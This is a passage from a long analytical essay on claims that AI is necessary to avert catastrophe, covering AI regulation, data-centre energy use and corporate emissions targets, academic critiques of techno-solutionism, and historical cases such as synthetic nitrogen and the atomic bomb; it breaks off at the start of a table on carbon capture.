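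Congress has still not given the companies the override of state laws they wanted. On 4 December 2026 the publication Transformer described three major federal proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some of those laws, though the company has said it will rewrite that part.

### Which decisions the argument changed

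| Decision | Main ground given | Role of the necessity argument |
|---|---|---|
| Energy emergency | Energy shortage | Accompanied a step Trump had already promised |
| Order to keep the Campbell coal plant open | Power shortage in the Midwest | Accompanied it |
| Louisiana gas plants | A large new customer | Hardly used |
| Data-centre permitting order | American lead, security and prosperity | Probably changed it |
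| Mississippi's permit exemption | Turbines on trailers, for under a year | Absent |
| Government's entry into the NAACP case | Executive power and national security | May have changed it |
| Senate vote on state AI laws | Not applicable | Failed to persuade |

The permitting order is the decision that the argument is most likely to have changed, because its benefits go specifically to AI. A general wish for more energy and fewer rules doesn't explain why a data centre qualifies when a steelworks that needs the same amount of power does not. However, the order reflects the argument about rivalry, and Trump did not go as far as saying that the country's survival was at stake.

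The government's reason for entering the NAACP case is less clear. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the Justice Department stepped in because enforcing federal law is the executive's job. Earthjustice called the government's claim that it can veto citizen lawsuits "unprecedented", which suggests that something unusual prompted it, and the military's use of Grok is an obvious possibility. But an administration that dislikes private environmental lawsuits might have wanted to set that precedent regardless of what the turbines were powering.

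None of these decisions rests on the promise that AI will solve climate change. *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump called concerns about both global warming and AI a "hoax". A president with that view has no use for a technology that would stop global warming. The promise is more useful to companies, which have customers, employees and climate targets of their own.

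### What happened to the climate targets

Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. In 2024 they were 51% above the 2019 level on the measure it uses for the target, and they reached a record in 2025. To meet the target from the 2024 figure, Google would have to cut emissions by about 17% a year. It has said that AI's growing energy demands may make reductions difficult.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Its emissions in the 2024 financial year were 23% above the 2020 level, and it attributed the rise to growth, including the expansion of AI and cloud computing. Much of the increase came from suppliers, who make the steel, concrete and chips for new data centres. Amazon, which has promised net zero emissions by 2040, reported a 6% rise in emissions in 2024 and blamed data-centre construction and delivery fuel.

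These companies did not formally abandon their targets when they reported higher emissions. They attributed the increases to growth, which is more candid than claiming that AI will offset the emissions later. A company can also keep a distant target through many years of rising emissions, because it doesn't have to admit failure until the date arrives. By March 2026, some observers worried that the data-centre boom was locking in fossil fuels, according to the Associated Press article *AI's arrival complicates Big Tech climate goals*.

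The companies have also bought a lot of clean power. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, but it reported that their energy emissions fell by 12% because new clean supplies had come online. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Restarting a closed reactor adds to the supply of clean power, whereas buying power from a plant that would have run anyway mostly changes who gets the credit for it.

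### Companies that asked for rules

Some companies have asked for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, and three months later the company backed a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. These cases don't fit the theory that the whole industry uses the necessity argument to escape regulation. But the rules concern safety, and Anthropic had also asked for 50 gigawatts of power.

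The White House has also asked the industry for commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

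The accord shows that an administration can argue for speed and still want some checks. But it is much weaker than a law because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty in court. SpaceX agreed to hire auditors for its AI while its subsidiary was arguing in Mississippi that citizens had no right to enforce the Clean Air Act against it.

### A limit in Ireland

In Ireland, officials have described data centres themselves as the threat. In 2021 the energy regulator warned that if it did nothing about their growth, the country could face rolling blackouts. The regulator gave the grid operator grounds to refuse new connections, and in practice new data centres could no longer connect around Dublin. This was a securitising move, since officials cited a threat to justify an exceptional measure, but the measure restricted the industry.

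The limit worked slowly. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies with earlier contracts kept expanding. Some developers who could not get a grid connection planned to burn gas on site instead. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power.

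### What critics want instead

Over 100 organisations signed *Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's joint statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It objects that companies and governments use the promise of "AI for the environment" to justify building more. It calls for disclosure of each data centre's water use, electricity use and actual fuel mix, an end to the industry's use of fossil fuels, and "moratoria or caps" on the industry's energy demand. It also calls for schools, hospitals and households to come first where power is scarce.

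The statement is also a securitising move. It refers to a "critical threshold" and to the boundaries of life-supporting planetary systems, and it calls for exceptional measures. It also cites an IEA forecast that data centres could use over 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026. Actual use in 2025 was less than half of that, though the forecast also counted cryptocurrency, which explains part of the difference. Critics who want companies to prove their climate claims should be equally careful with forecasts of harm.

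Disclosure is the easiest demand to defend, because companies already meter their electricity. They may object that detailed figures would reveal trade secrets, such as how much computing a new model needs, but independently audited annual totals for each site would reveal much less. The European Union already requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but it publishes only combined figures, so neighbours learn little about a particular site. Disclosure also changes nothing by itself. The NAACP's lawsuit relies on estimates of what the turbines could emit. Measured figures would have helped either the plaintiffs or xAI, but somebody would still have had to sue.

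The demand for clean power is harder to meet quickly. The coalition wants new, locally produced renewable energy and calls nuclear power largely "a dangerous distraction". That is a fair criticism of small modular reactors, which will take years to arrive. But rejecting power from a restarted reactor makes it harder to stop data centres from using gas, which is the coalition's main aim. Requiring local power could also rule out a sunny or windy site 300 kilometres away that would cut more emissions for the same money.

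A moratorium protects the people who live near a proposed site from noise and fumes, but its effect on the climate depends on where the data centre goes instead. A centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 0.88 terawatt-hours. That causes about 175,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid that emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 525,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 600 grams. Emissions triple if a region with clean power turns the centre away and a region with coal accepts it, and fall to zero if nobody builds it. A national or international moratorium therefore makes more sense than a local one as climate policy, although a local one is much easier to get.

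A cap on energy use would also leave companies to decide what to cut. They would presumably keep whatever earns the most per kilowatt-hour, which might be advertising tools or coding agents, and drop research that earns little. Critics who say that useful climate applications need little electricity could propose exempting small systems or reserving some computing for public research. A carbon price, or Ireland's rule on additional renewables, would limit pollution without requiring officials to rank uses of AI.

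AI safety researchers also ask for limits on computing, but they want to restrict the training of dangerous models. A law for one purpose would do little for the other. Freezing data centres' total electricity use at the 2025 level would not prevent the training of a leading model, because that training can take such a small share of the electricity. If the largest training runs were banned, the turbines in Southaven could still run to serve xAI's existing customers.

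## Critics who treat the argument as a pattern of persuasion

Securitisation theory describes how a warning can lead people to accept exceptional measures whether or not it is true. Other critics study the necessity argument in a similar way, looking at how speakers define a problem, which alternatives they leave out and who gains. They mostly leave the emissions figures to people like Joshi. Their accounts can help explain why a weak argument succeeds, but an argument may follow a familiar pattern and still be sound.

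### Solutionism and promises

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, popularised the term "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* to describe the habit of recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem that a computer can solve. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin with a camera in its lid that photographed people's rubbish and posted the pictures on Facebook, where friends could see who wasn't recycling. Its designers treated waste as a matter of careless households, when they could also have asked why shops sell so much packaging.

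On this account, the damage happens early, when someone defines the problem to suit a tool. Some technical fixes count against the theory because they work without much political change. Households and businesses in Pakistan imported around 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because grid power was expensive and unreliable, and this did not require the country to settle its climate politics first.

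Hassabis is a poor example of a solutionist. His doubts about collective action may be misplaced, but he didn't mistake a political problem for a technical one. Huang, whose only advice on climate change was to embrace AI, is a better example.

The French sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, explains how one option among several comes to look like the only one. A promoter picks an urgent problem that everyone recognises and says, in effect, "You have a problem and I have the solution." To make the promise seem legitimate, the promoter appeals to progress, to a race with other countries or to a moral duty. To make it credible, the promoter needs support from specialists, and often cites a regularity such as Moore's law, which makes further progress look natural. The promoter also has to make rival options seem exhausted. Once money, staff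 and regulations start to follow the promise, the neglected rivals fall behind and the technology does become hard to do without.

Joly gives a French example. Promoters of genetically modified crops accused activists of obstructing treatment for children with cystic fibrosis, because the activists opposed a maize that produced an enzyme used to treat the disease. It then turned out there were alternatives to the modified plants.

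The theory predicts that rival technologies lose support, but so far this hasn't happened in the climate case. AI hasn't led investors to abandon solar panels and batteries, and the companies that build data centres are among the largest buyers of clean power. Joly also expects promoters to tell investors that a technology is revolutionary and a worried public that it is nothing unusual. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because even its critics say it tells both audiences that self-improving AI is momentous.

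Joly's preferred alternative is "collective experimentation", in which professionals and the people affected by a problem try out solutions together, as programmers do with open-source software. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) returns to the idea after four case studies in fields such as genetics and nuclear energy. Joly concedes that the process is laborious and slow. That makes it hard to recommend to someone who supports AI because they think time is short.

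### Arguments for putting off climate policy

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments used to justify doing little about climate change without denying that it exists. The arguments fall into four groups: that we are not responsible for acting, that large changes are unnecessary, that the downsides of cutting emissions outweigh the benefits, and that it is too late to cut them. The researchers drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it with news coverage and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. The list shows that people make these arguments, but not how often.

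Two of the 12 arguments for delay that Lamb and colleagues identify match the climate version of the necessity argument. "Technological optimism" is the claim that technical progress will soon bring emissions down, and people often use it to argue that strict policies are unnecessary. "Change is impossible" is the claim that societies can't reorganise themselves on the scale required. Schmidt combined the two in his 2024 remark about betting on AI. Lamb and colleagues describe this combination, in which despair about politics shifts attention from strict policies to technology.

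Whether such a remark delays climate action depends on what else the speaker supports. Someone who expects AI to help and also campaigns for a carbon tax isn't delaying it. Lamb and colleagues accept that these arguments often contain partial truths, that people may make them in good faith, and that faith in technology is sometimes justified. Calling a pessimist's view of climate politics a delay discourse also doesn't rebut it, because the pessimist can be right, as Schmidt has been so far.

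Two other scholars, Pflieger and De Pryck, objected that the list ignored who was speaking. A lobbyist and a poor community might both call a fuel tax unfair, for very different reasons. Lamb and Mattila responded in *Intent in climate delay discourses* (2025) by reviewing how researchers judge whether someone means to mislead. Most look at the speaker's interests, behaviour and track record. Lamb and Mattila recommend stating the result as a degree of confidence, such as "more likely" or "unlikely". They also distinguish intent, which observers can infer from conduct, from motive, which nobody can observe.

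### Hype and ideology

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term. In their account, people talk about software as if it could think, managers buy it for fear of being left behind, and workers and public services suffer when it performs badly. They regard predictions of both utopia and doom as advertising, because both make the product sound immensely powerful. This would explain why an executive might warn the public about his own technology.

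If these critics are right, AI systems should keep falling short of what their sellers promise. In several fields, they no longer do. Rehak, who criticises AI stories along similar lines, wrote in 2025 that language models imitate styles of text and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that this was wrong. Critics of hype also make factual claims about machines, and those claims can go out of date too.

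Rehak also quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 about daily reports that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take over people's jobs. Computers now do the first three extremely well, so the reports were decades early rather than false. In the necessity argument, that error can be just as serious, because a remedy that arrives fifty years late cannot avert a catastrophe expected in twenty.

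Bender and Hanna's criticism is more durable when it concerns particular products. They tell readers to ask what a system automates, how it was tested and who benefits. Microsoft's claim that faster programming helps the climate holds up poorly under all three questions, however well the program writes code.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the argument's origins. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which promotes using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that wealthy believers fund efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and that the promise of utopia makes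 harm to people alive today seem minor. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they prefer systems with a defined purpose.

The history may explain why some people want such AI, but it isn't evidence of whether the AI would cure cancer. It also doesn't reliably predict what believers will recommend. Bostrom accepted far longer delays when he counted future generations than when he counted only people alive now, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who belong to one of the seven movements, want a global ban. Pérez-Urbina, who studied executives' writing, notes that longtermism can either contribute to criticism of AI or make AI seem necessary.

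Money is a rival explanation for the risks that AI laboratories take. Human-level AI would attract investors with no ideology if it were worth as much as Russell expects. One test would be to compare laboratories run by believers with laboratories run by people who only want profit. If both take the same risks, ideology does little to explain why they take them.

### Scoring fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure the pattern by looking for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. The doctrine has four parts: framing social issues as technical ones, solutionism, a conviction that technology is better than the alternatives, and a near-religious confidence in its power.

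He began with 19 executives and investors and found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words. From these he kept two texts each by the seven people who had written the most: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. The study omits Hassabis, Musk and Huang, the three executives whose remarks come closest to the necessity argument. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing eligible because he excluded interviews and short posts.

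Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences with codes. For instance, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for describing a utopian future. He counted how often each code appeared per 1,000 words and weighted it by one or two. He demonstrates the calculation on an imaginary text of 2,000 words.

| Item | Sentences | Per 1,000 words | Weight | Points |
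|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as the driver of progress | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Efficiency as the main value | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Replies to concerns that reinforce the doctrine | | | | 2 |
| **Pro total** | | | | **10** |
| Statements that contradict the doctrine | | | | 1 |
| Replies to concerns that resist the doctrine | | | | 4 |
| **Anti total** | | | | **5** |

The first score, adherence, is the pro total minus the anti total:

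10 − 5 = 5

The second, balance, is the smaller total divided by the sum of both:

5 / (10 + 5) ≈ 0.33

Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. The example therefore favours the doctrine but includes a fair amount of the opposing view.

He chose the weights himself, counting core beliefs and forceful replies double. That is reasonable, but the scores are sensitive to it. If treating technology as the driver of progress had a weight of one, the pro total in the example would fall to 7, adherence would drop from 5 to 2, and balance would rise to about 0.42.

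A more serious limitation is that the coding doesn't account for whether a sentence is true. When a writer such as Altman rebuts a concern, the rebuttal adds a point to the pro total even if it is correct. The scores can show that a text is enthusiastic, but judging whether the enthusiasm is excessive requires outside evidence.

Pérez-Urbina found that ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman writes that everyone's lives can one day be better than anyone's life is now, and presents AI as the product of thousands of years of discovery. Pérez-Urbina thinks this combination makes huge investment look natural and desirable. It differs from the necessity argument because a writer can expect technology to bring utopia without naming a catastrophe or claiming that nothing else would avert it.

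He also found that 13 of the texts acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no concerns. But the 13 include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which scored strongly against the doctrine overall. If every text that mentions a risk shows the pattern, the pattern can't be used to distinguish token concessions from sincere ones.

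Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, Khosla's 2017 essay was close to neutral, and one of Taneja's was almost perfectly balanced. Five of the seven speakers scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. This could easily be chance, since seven coin tosses produce five or more heads about 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina also warns that a writer may change tone for a different audience without changing his mind. Altman's score jumped between a newspaper article in July 2024 and a personal essay that September.

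Pérez-Urbina uses a kinder name, "benign techno-optimism", for hopeful texts that also take non-technical remedies seriously, such as Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. But he adds that this moderation could be a "strategic shield" against tougher criticism. On that view, nothing executives write could clear them of suspicion, whether they ignore risks, admit them or balance them. His solution is to compare what executives write with what their companies do, especially in lobbying, which is a good test and doesn't require coding sentences.

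### Does it persuade anyone?

Pérez-Urbina didn't study audiences, but suggests that others do so with surveys and experiments. Leach showed that senators repeated witnesses' claims at hearings, but couldn't show that the witnesses had changed anyone's mind.

Researchers know more about climate messages. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), the researchers behind a 2024 survey of more than 1,500 Americans report that large parts of the public hold beliefs that match the delay arguments. The survey can't show that the arguments produced those beliefs, because people who already dislike climate policy may adopt whatever argument against it is available.

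*Discourses of climate inaction undermine public support for 1.5 °C lifestyles*, by Cherry, Verfuerth and Demski, reports on workshops across the UK in 2020 and 2021 in which members of the public discussed what a low-carbon future might look like. In a later presentation, *Narratives of climate inaction undermining public support for low-carbon futures*, Cherry and Demski said that people supported many low-carbon changes in principle, but that arguments for delay limited their belief that the changes could be made fairly. Workshops can show how people reason, but without a comparison group they can't show what the same people would have thought if they had never heard the arguments.

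Two experiments on whether hearing about a climate technology makes people less willing to act on emissions had different results. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave some of 984 American adults information about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Those who read about carbon removal in general, or about either of two industrial methods, saw climate change as less threatening, which indirectly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of more than 650 Germans about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, then let all the participants pay to offset emissions. Those who had heard about the particles bought more offsets than the others.

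A possible explanation is that people find carbon removal reassuring but see spraying particles into the sky as desperate. If so, the effect of promising an AI remedy would depend on the remedy, and Hassabis's perfect battery would probably reassure people.

There is little evidence on AI itself. Zhang and Dafoe ran an experiment on the race with China as part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Some participants read that the United States must invest to avoid falling behind, others read about the dangers of an arms race, and others about humanity's common interests. All then rated two policies, investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. Only those who read about the dangers clearly preferred cooperation. Those who read the case for racing showed no clear preference, and many participants supported both policies. The experiment came four years before ChatGPT, so opinions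 may be firmer now.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that Schmidt founded to help the United States compete in technology. Years of talk about a race had evidently not persuaded most people to give up the rules. The poll can't show whether they would have wanted even stricter rules if they had never heard about the race.

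There seems to be no published experiment on the climate version, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that AI will help to stop climate change, tell a second that only AI can stop it, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three about a carbon tax and a local data centre. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably.

### What Eric Schmidt's business proves

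Schmidt co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build data centres and power plants in West Texas. The Real Deal's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt-backed firm teams up with Texas land baron* (2025) reported in December that Bolt had raised 150 million dollars and that the landowner Texas Pacific Land was investing another 50 million. Blum (2026), in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, counts the 50 million as part of the 150 million. Bolt intends to start with gas, grow to 1 gigawatt, and eventually reach 10 gigawatts with wind, solar, batteries and nuclear power. A gigawatt of gas power running all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

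In his March 2026 Fortune article, Schmidt recommended data centres with their own power sources, which Bolt offers. Fortune gave his position at Bolt next to his byline, but he didn't mention the company in the text. He wrote that data centres can raise electricity prices by up to 25% in the areas where they cluster. Most data-centre owners would find that awkward to say, but Schmidt is selling an alternative to the grid.

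Schmidt may have said he would bet on AI because he stood to make money from it. He made the remark 14 months before Bolt launched, so Bolt doesn't fit this explanation very well, but he already had money in AI, including an early investment in Anthropic. The order of events would also fit if he sincerely thought that energy would hold AI back and invested accordingly. In *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026), he gives almost exactly that reason for founding Bolt and adds that he feels a responsibility to shape AI for the benefit of the world.

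Schmidt gets a mixed result on Lamb and Mattila's three tests. He now has an interest in selling gas-fired power. His behaviour matches the climate wager, with gas first and clean energy later, and he gave Blum no date for the switch. But his track record hardly looks like that of someone who has spent years trying to obstruct climate policy. In 2014, when he was Google's chairman, he said the company would leave ALEC, a conservative policy group, because its members were "literally lying" about climate change.

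Even a clear finding of bad intent would not settle whether energy is the main constraint on AI. Schmidt's financial interest in the claim should make listeners rely less on his word. Suppose a listener thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a disinterested expert would assert it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, hearing the expert assert it should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. If a businessman who profits from the claim would assert it 95% of the time when it is true and 80% when it is false, hearing him should raise the estimate only to about 54%. The conflict of interest removes most of the support his word would have given, but it does not push the estimate below 50%.

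Schmidt's shares in Bolt matter only where he asks people to take his word. He told Blum that demand for computing was "virtually infinite", and listeners are entitled to discount that heavily. In his article he cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028. His shares have no bearing on whether that projection is right, and anyone can look it up and examine its assumptions.

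### The critics' own warnings

Joly's description of a promise fits many warnings just as well. Yudkowsky and Soares name a catastrophe, propose a global ban as the one remedy, and say that time is short and weaker measures will fail. Joly saw the same pattern in the dispute over genetically modified crops, where opponents answered extravagant promises with talk of a conspiracy, and each side became trapped in its own exaggerations.

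Pérez-Urbina, an academic critic, compares the doctrine he studies to a contagion that can "infect" well-meant work. He hopes to build an AI tool that would diagnose the doctrine in other people's writing, though under his coding scheme, answering a concern with a technical solution earns two points for the doctrine. He anticipates the objection that his tool is such a solution, says it is meant to raise awareness and not to fix anything, and calls himself a techno-optimist.

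Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "near-term necessity" to bring AI within the limits of the Earth's systems. They admit that their report may look techno-pessimistic, because they set out to study risks. They also used AI programs to polish and translate their text, but this doesn't show whether their warnings are sound, just as Schmidt's connection to Bolt doesn't show whether his are.

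In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Paul Stern (2020) replied to Lamb and colleagues that people who want climate action also use arguments that delay it, for instance when they insist on transformational change and reject smaller steps. His point is awkward for Lamb and colleagues, who made "non-transformative solutions" one of their four categories of delay.

Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Torres all argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Headlines are only mild exposure to the argument, and legislators with limited time may behave differently from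 survey participants. Still, the experiments are better evidence against the distraction claim than anyone has yet produced for it.

The critics' best reply is that they use the pattern to decide what to check. Arguments with the shape Joly describes usually omit a comparison with alternatives, so someone who knows the pattern will ask for one. It is right to ask in the case of AI and the climate, because speakers rarely make the comparison. Supporters of a proposed ban on advanced AI should likewise explain why licensing, testing or a limited pause wouldn't be enough.

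Critics can also say that the people making the argument have more power to affect others. Schmidt can build a gas plant in Texas, while a sociologist's exaggeration usually does little harm. It is fair to expect stronger evidence from people whose plans would burden others, but that includes some critics. A mistaken ban on advanced AI could lead to a great many deaths, so people who want a ban need much stronger evidence than campaigners who only want companies to publish their electricity use.

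## Earlier technologies described as the only remedy

People have argued before that only a new technology could avert a catastrophe, and some of those arguments are old enough to judge by their results. The three below turned out very differently. Chemists learned to make fertiliser using nitrogen from the air. Physicists built an atomic bomb to deter Germany from using one, but Germany had not built one. Carbon capture, which climate planners have counted on for more than twenty years, still barely reduces the world's emissions.

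### Fertiliser from the air

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes, in his *Address of the President before the British Association*, warned that England and all "civilized nations" were in "deadly peril of not having enough to eat". The world had 516.5 million bread-eaters and was adding more than 6 million a year. He calculated that even if farmers ploughed every suitable acre, wheat would keep up with population only until 1931. After that they would need bigger harvests from the same land, which would require nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use it only after it has been "fixed" in a compound such as nitrate. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," Crookes said.

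Crookes took the alternatives seriously. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, and the world had nearly used up its guano (seabird droppings). Clover fixes nitrogen through bacteria on its roots, but land sown with it too often turned barren. British towns flushed 16 million pounds' worth of nitrogen into the sea each year, and nobody had found a good general way to recover it. The remaining source was Chile's nitrate deposits. He estimated from the results of a long field trial that raising the world's average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile's deposits would last about four years at that rate.

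His own remedy was to burn the nitrogen in air with an electric arc. Laboratory results suggested that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours to make and, with cheap hydropower from Niagara, would cost 5 pounds, compared with 7 pounds 10 shillings for Chilean nitrate. He also said, mistakenly, that Niagara alone could power the whole scheme. On his figures, making 12 million tons a year would need about 19 gigawatts of continuous power, more than three times what the entire river could generate with perfect turbines.

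Crookes was right about the problem, but a better method soon overtook his solution, the arc, which Norwegian factories had used since 1905. In 1909 Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned this into an industrial process.

He also invited his listeners to judge the forecast in thirty years. When the Association met in Bristol again in September 1930, its president, F. O. Bower, said scientists had saved the world from a wheat famine, according to *Debt to Science*, a newspaper article in Papers Past. Another article in Papers Past, from that October, said the new nitrogen had so far had "little, if any, effect upon wheat production" and had mainly upset the nitrogen market.

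The October article is more convincing. Farmers had a glut of wheat in 1931, and Canada, whose prospects Crookes had thought exaggerated, was sowing about 25 million acres. The economist Joseph Davis examined in 1932 why the forecast had been so wrong, and concluded that the main obstacles to better living standards were "political and social factors", according to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975).

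Crookes also saw no substitute for wheat unless Europeans could be persuaded to eat maize or rye, and he thought no other grain was as good for "muscle and brains". Part of the catastrophe he feared was that, without fixed nitrogen, the "great Caucasian race" would lose its leading place to peoples who did not live on wheat. By defining the danger as a shortage of wheat, he ruled out the foods that most of the world already ate.

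Over a longer period, though, he was close to right. By common estimates, synthetic nitrogen now helps grow the food of roughly half the world's people. Some of them could still be fed without it if people ate less meat and recycled more manure, but feeding more than 8 billion people that way would be extremely difficult. Synthetic nitrogen was unnecessary in 1931 but very hard to do without by the end of the century, partly because it had helped the population grow.

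Fixed nitrogen is also used to make explosives, and Crookes listed "the extinction of gunpowder" among the consequences of running out. During the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and German factories used ammonia from the Haber-Bosch process to make explosives for shells. Without it, Germany might have run short of explosives well before 1918. Anyone who had judged the process only as a remedy for hunger would have missed this use.

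### The bomb that Germany did not build

The *Letter from Albert Einstein to Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), written in August, reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), written the following March by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained to the British government how a uranium bomb could work. They wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the weapon.

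Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that they did not know whether Germany was working on a bomb, and wrote that it was "quite possible that nobody in Germany" had yet had the idea. They suggested finding out by, for example, tracking German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method for separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. They did not discuss sabotage, which the Allies later used against a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for nuclear research.

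The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, or 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate. These figures come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which argues that Germany never started a bomb programme. Nobody there worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had apparently done in a few days. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists tried as hard as their resources allowed, but the paper sharply disputes this. Both sides accept that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

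The fear of a German bomb still had enormous effects. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much in its own bomb without credible reports of a German project. The Allies' decision to start was probably reasonable. Even with hindsight, Popp and colleagues think that a crash programme begun by mid-1940 might just have given Germany a few plutonium bombs by 1944, and nobody in Britain could have known that Germany would not begin one.

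It is harder to defend what happened as the evidence came in. Peierls himself read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found them "reassuring", because they gave no sign that a project was absorbing the country's scientists. The journals were not proof, and in March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that one revealing German paper could be a deliberate deception. But by November an American mission sent to investigate had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

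Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the work to deter Hitler, so that the bomb "should not be used", as he put it in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he called fear of the Germans "the only reason" he took part. When he arrived in January 1944 and saw how much effort the Americans needed, he began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb. At a dinner in March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He resigned once he learned that the Germans had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

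In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls why colleagues who shared his original motive stayed on the project. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become too large and expensive to stop.

The planners may never have shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. IEER's *Always the target* cites fragmentary evidence that as early as May 1943 the planners expected to use it against Japanese forces, although the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. In July 1945, less than three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, Leo Szilard and other project scientists reminded the president in a petition that the danger of a German atomic attack was "averted" (Nuclear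 Museum, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, 1945).

Historians still argue about whether the atomic bombing of Japan was needed to end the war, or whether a blockade, an invasion, Soviet entry into the war or softer surrender terms would have been enough. Frisch and Peierls discussed none of these alternatives in their case for building the bomb, so that case could not justify the later decision to use it.

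### Carbon capture and other climate promises

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) describes a longer series of promises. Between 1992 and 2015, governments changed the form of their climate targets several times, and in each period new technologies seemed to offer a cheaper way to meet them.

| Summit | Form of the target | Promised technology | Result by 2020 |
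|---|---|---|---|
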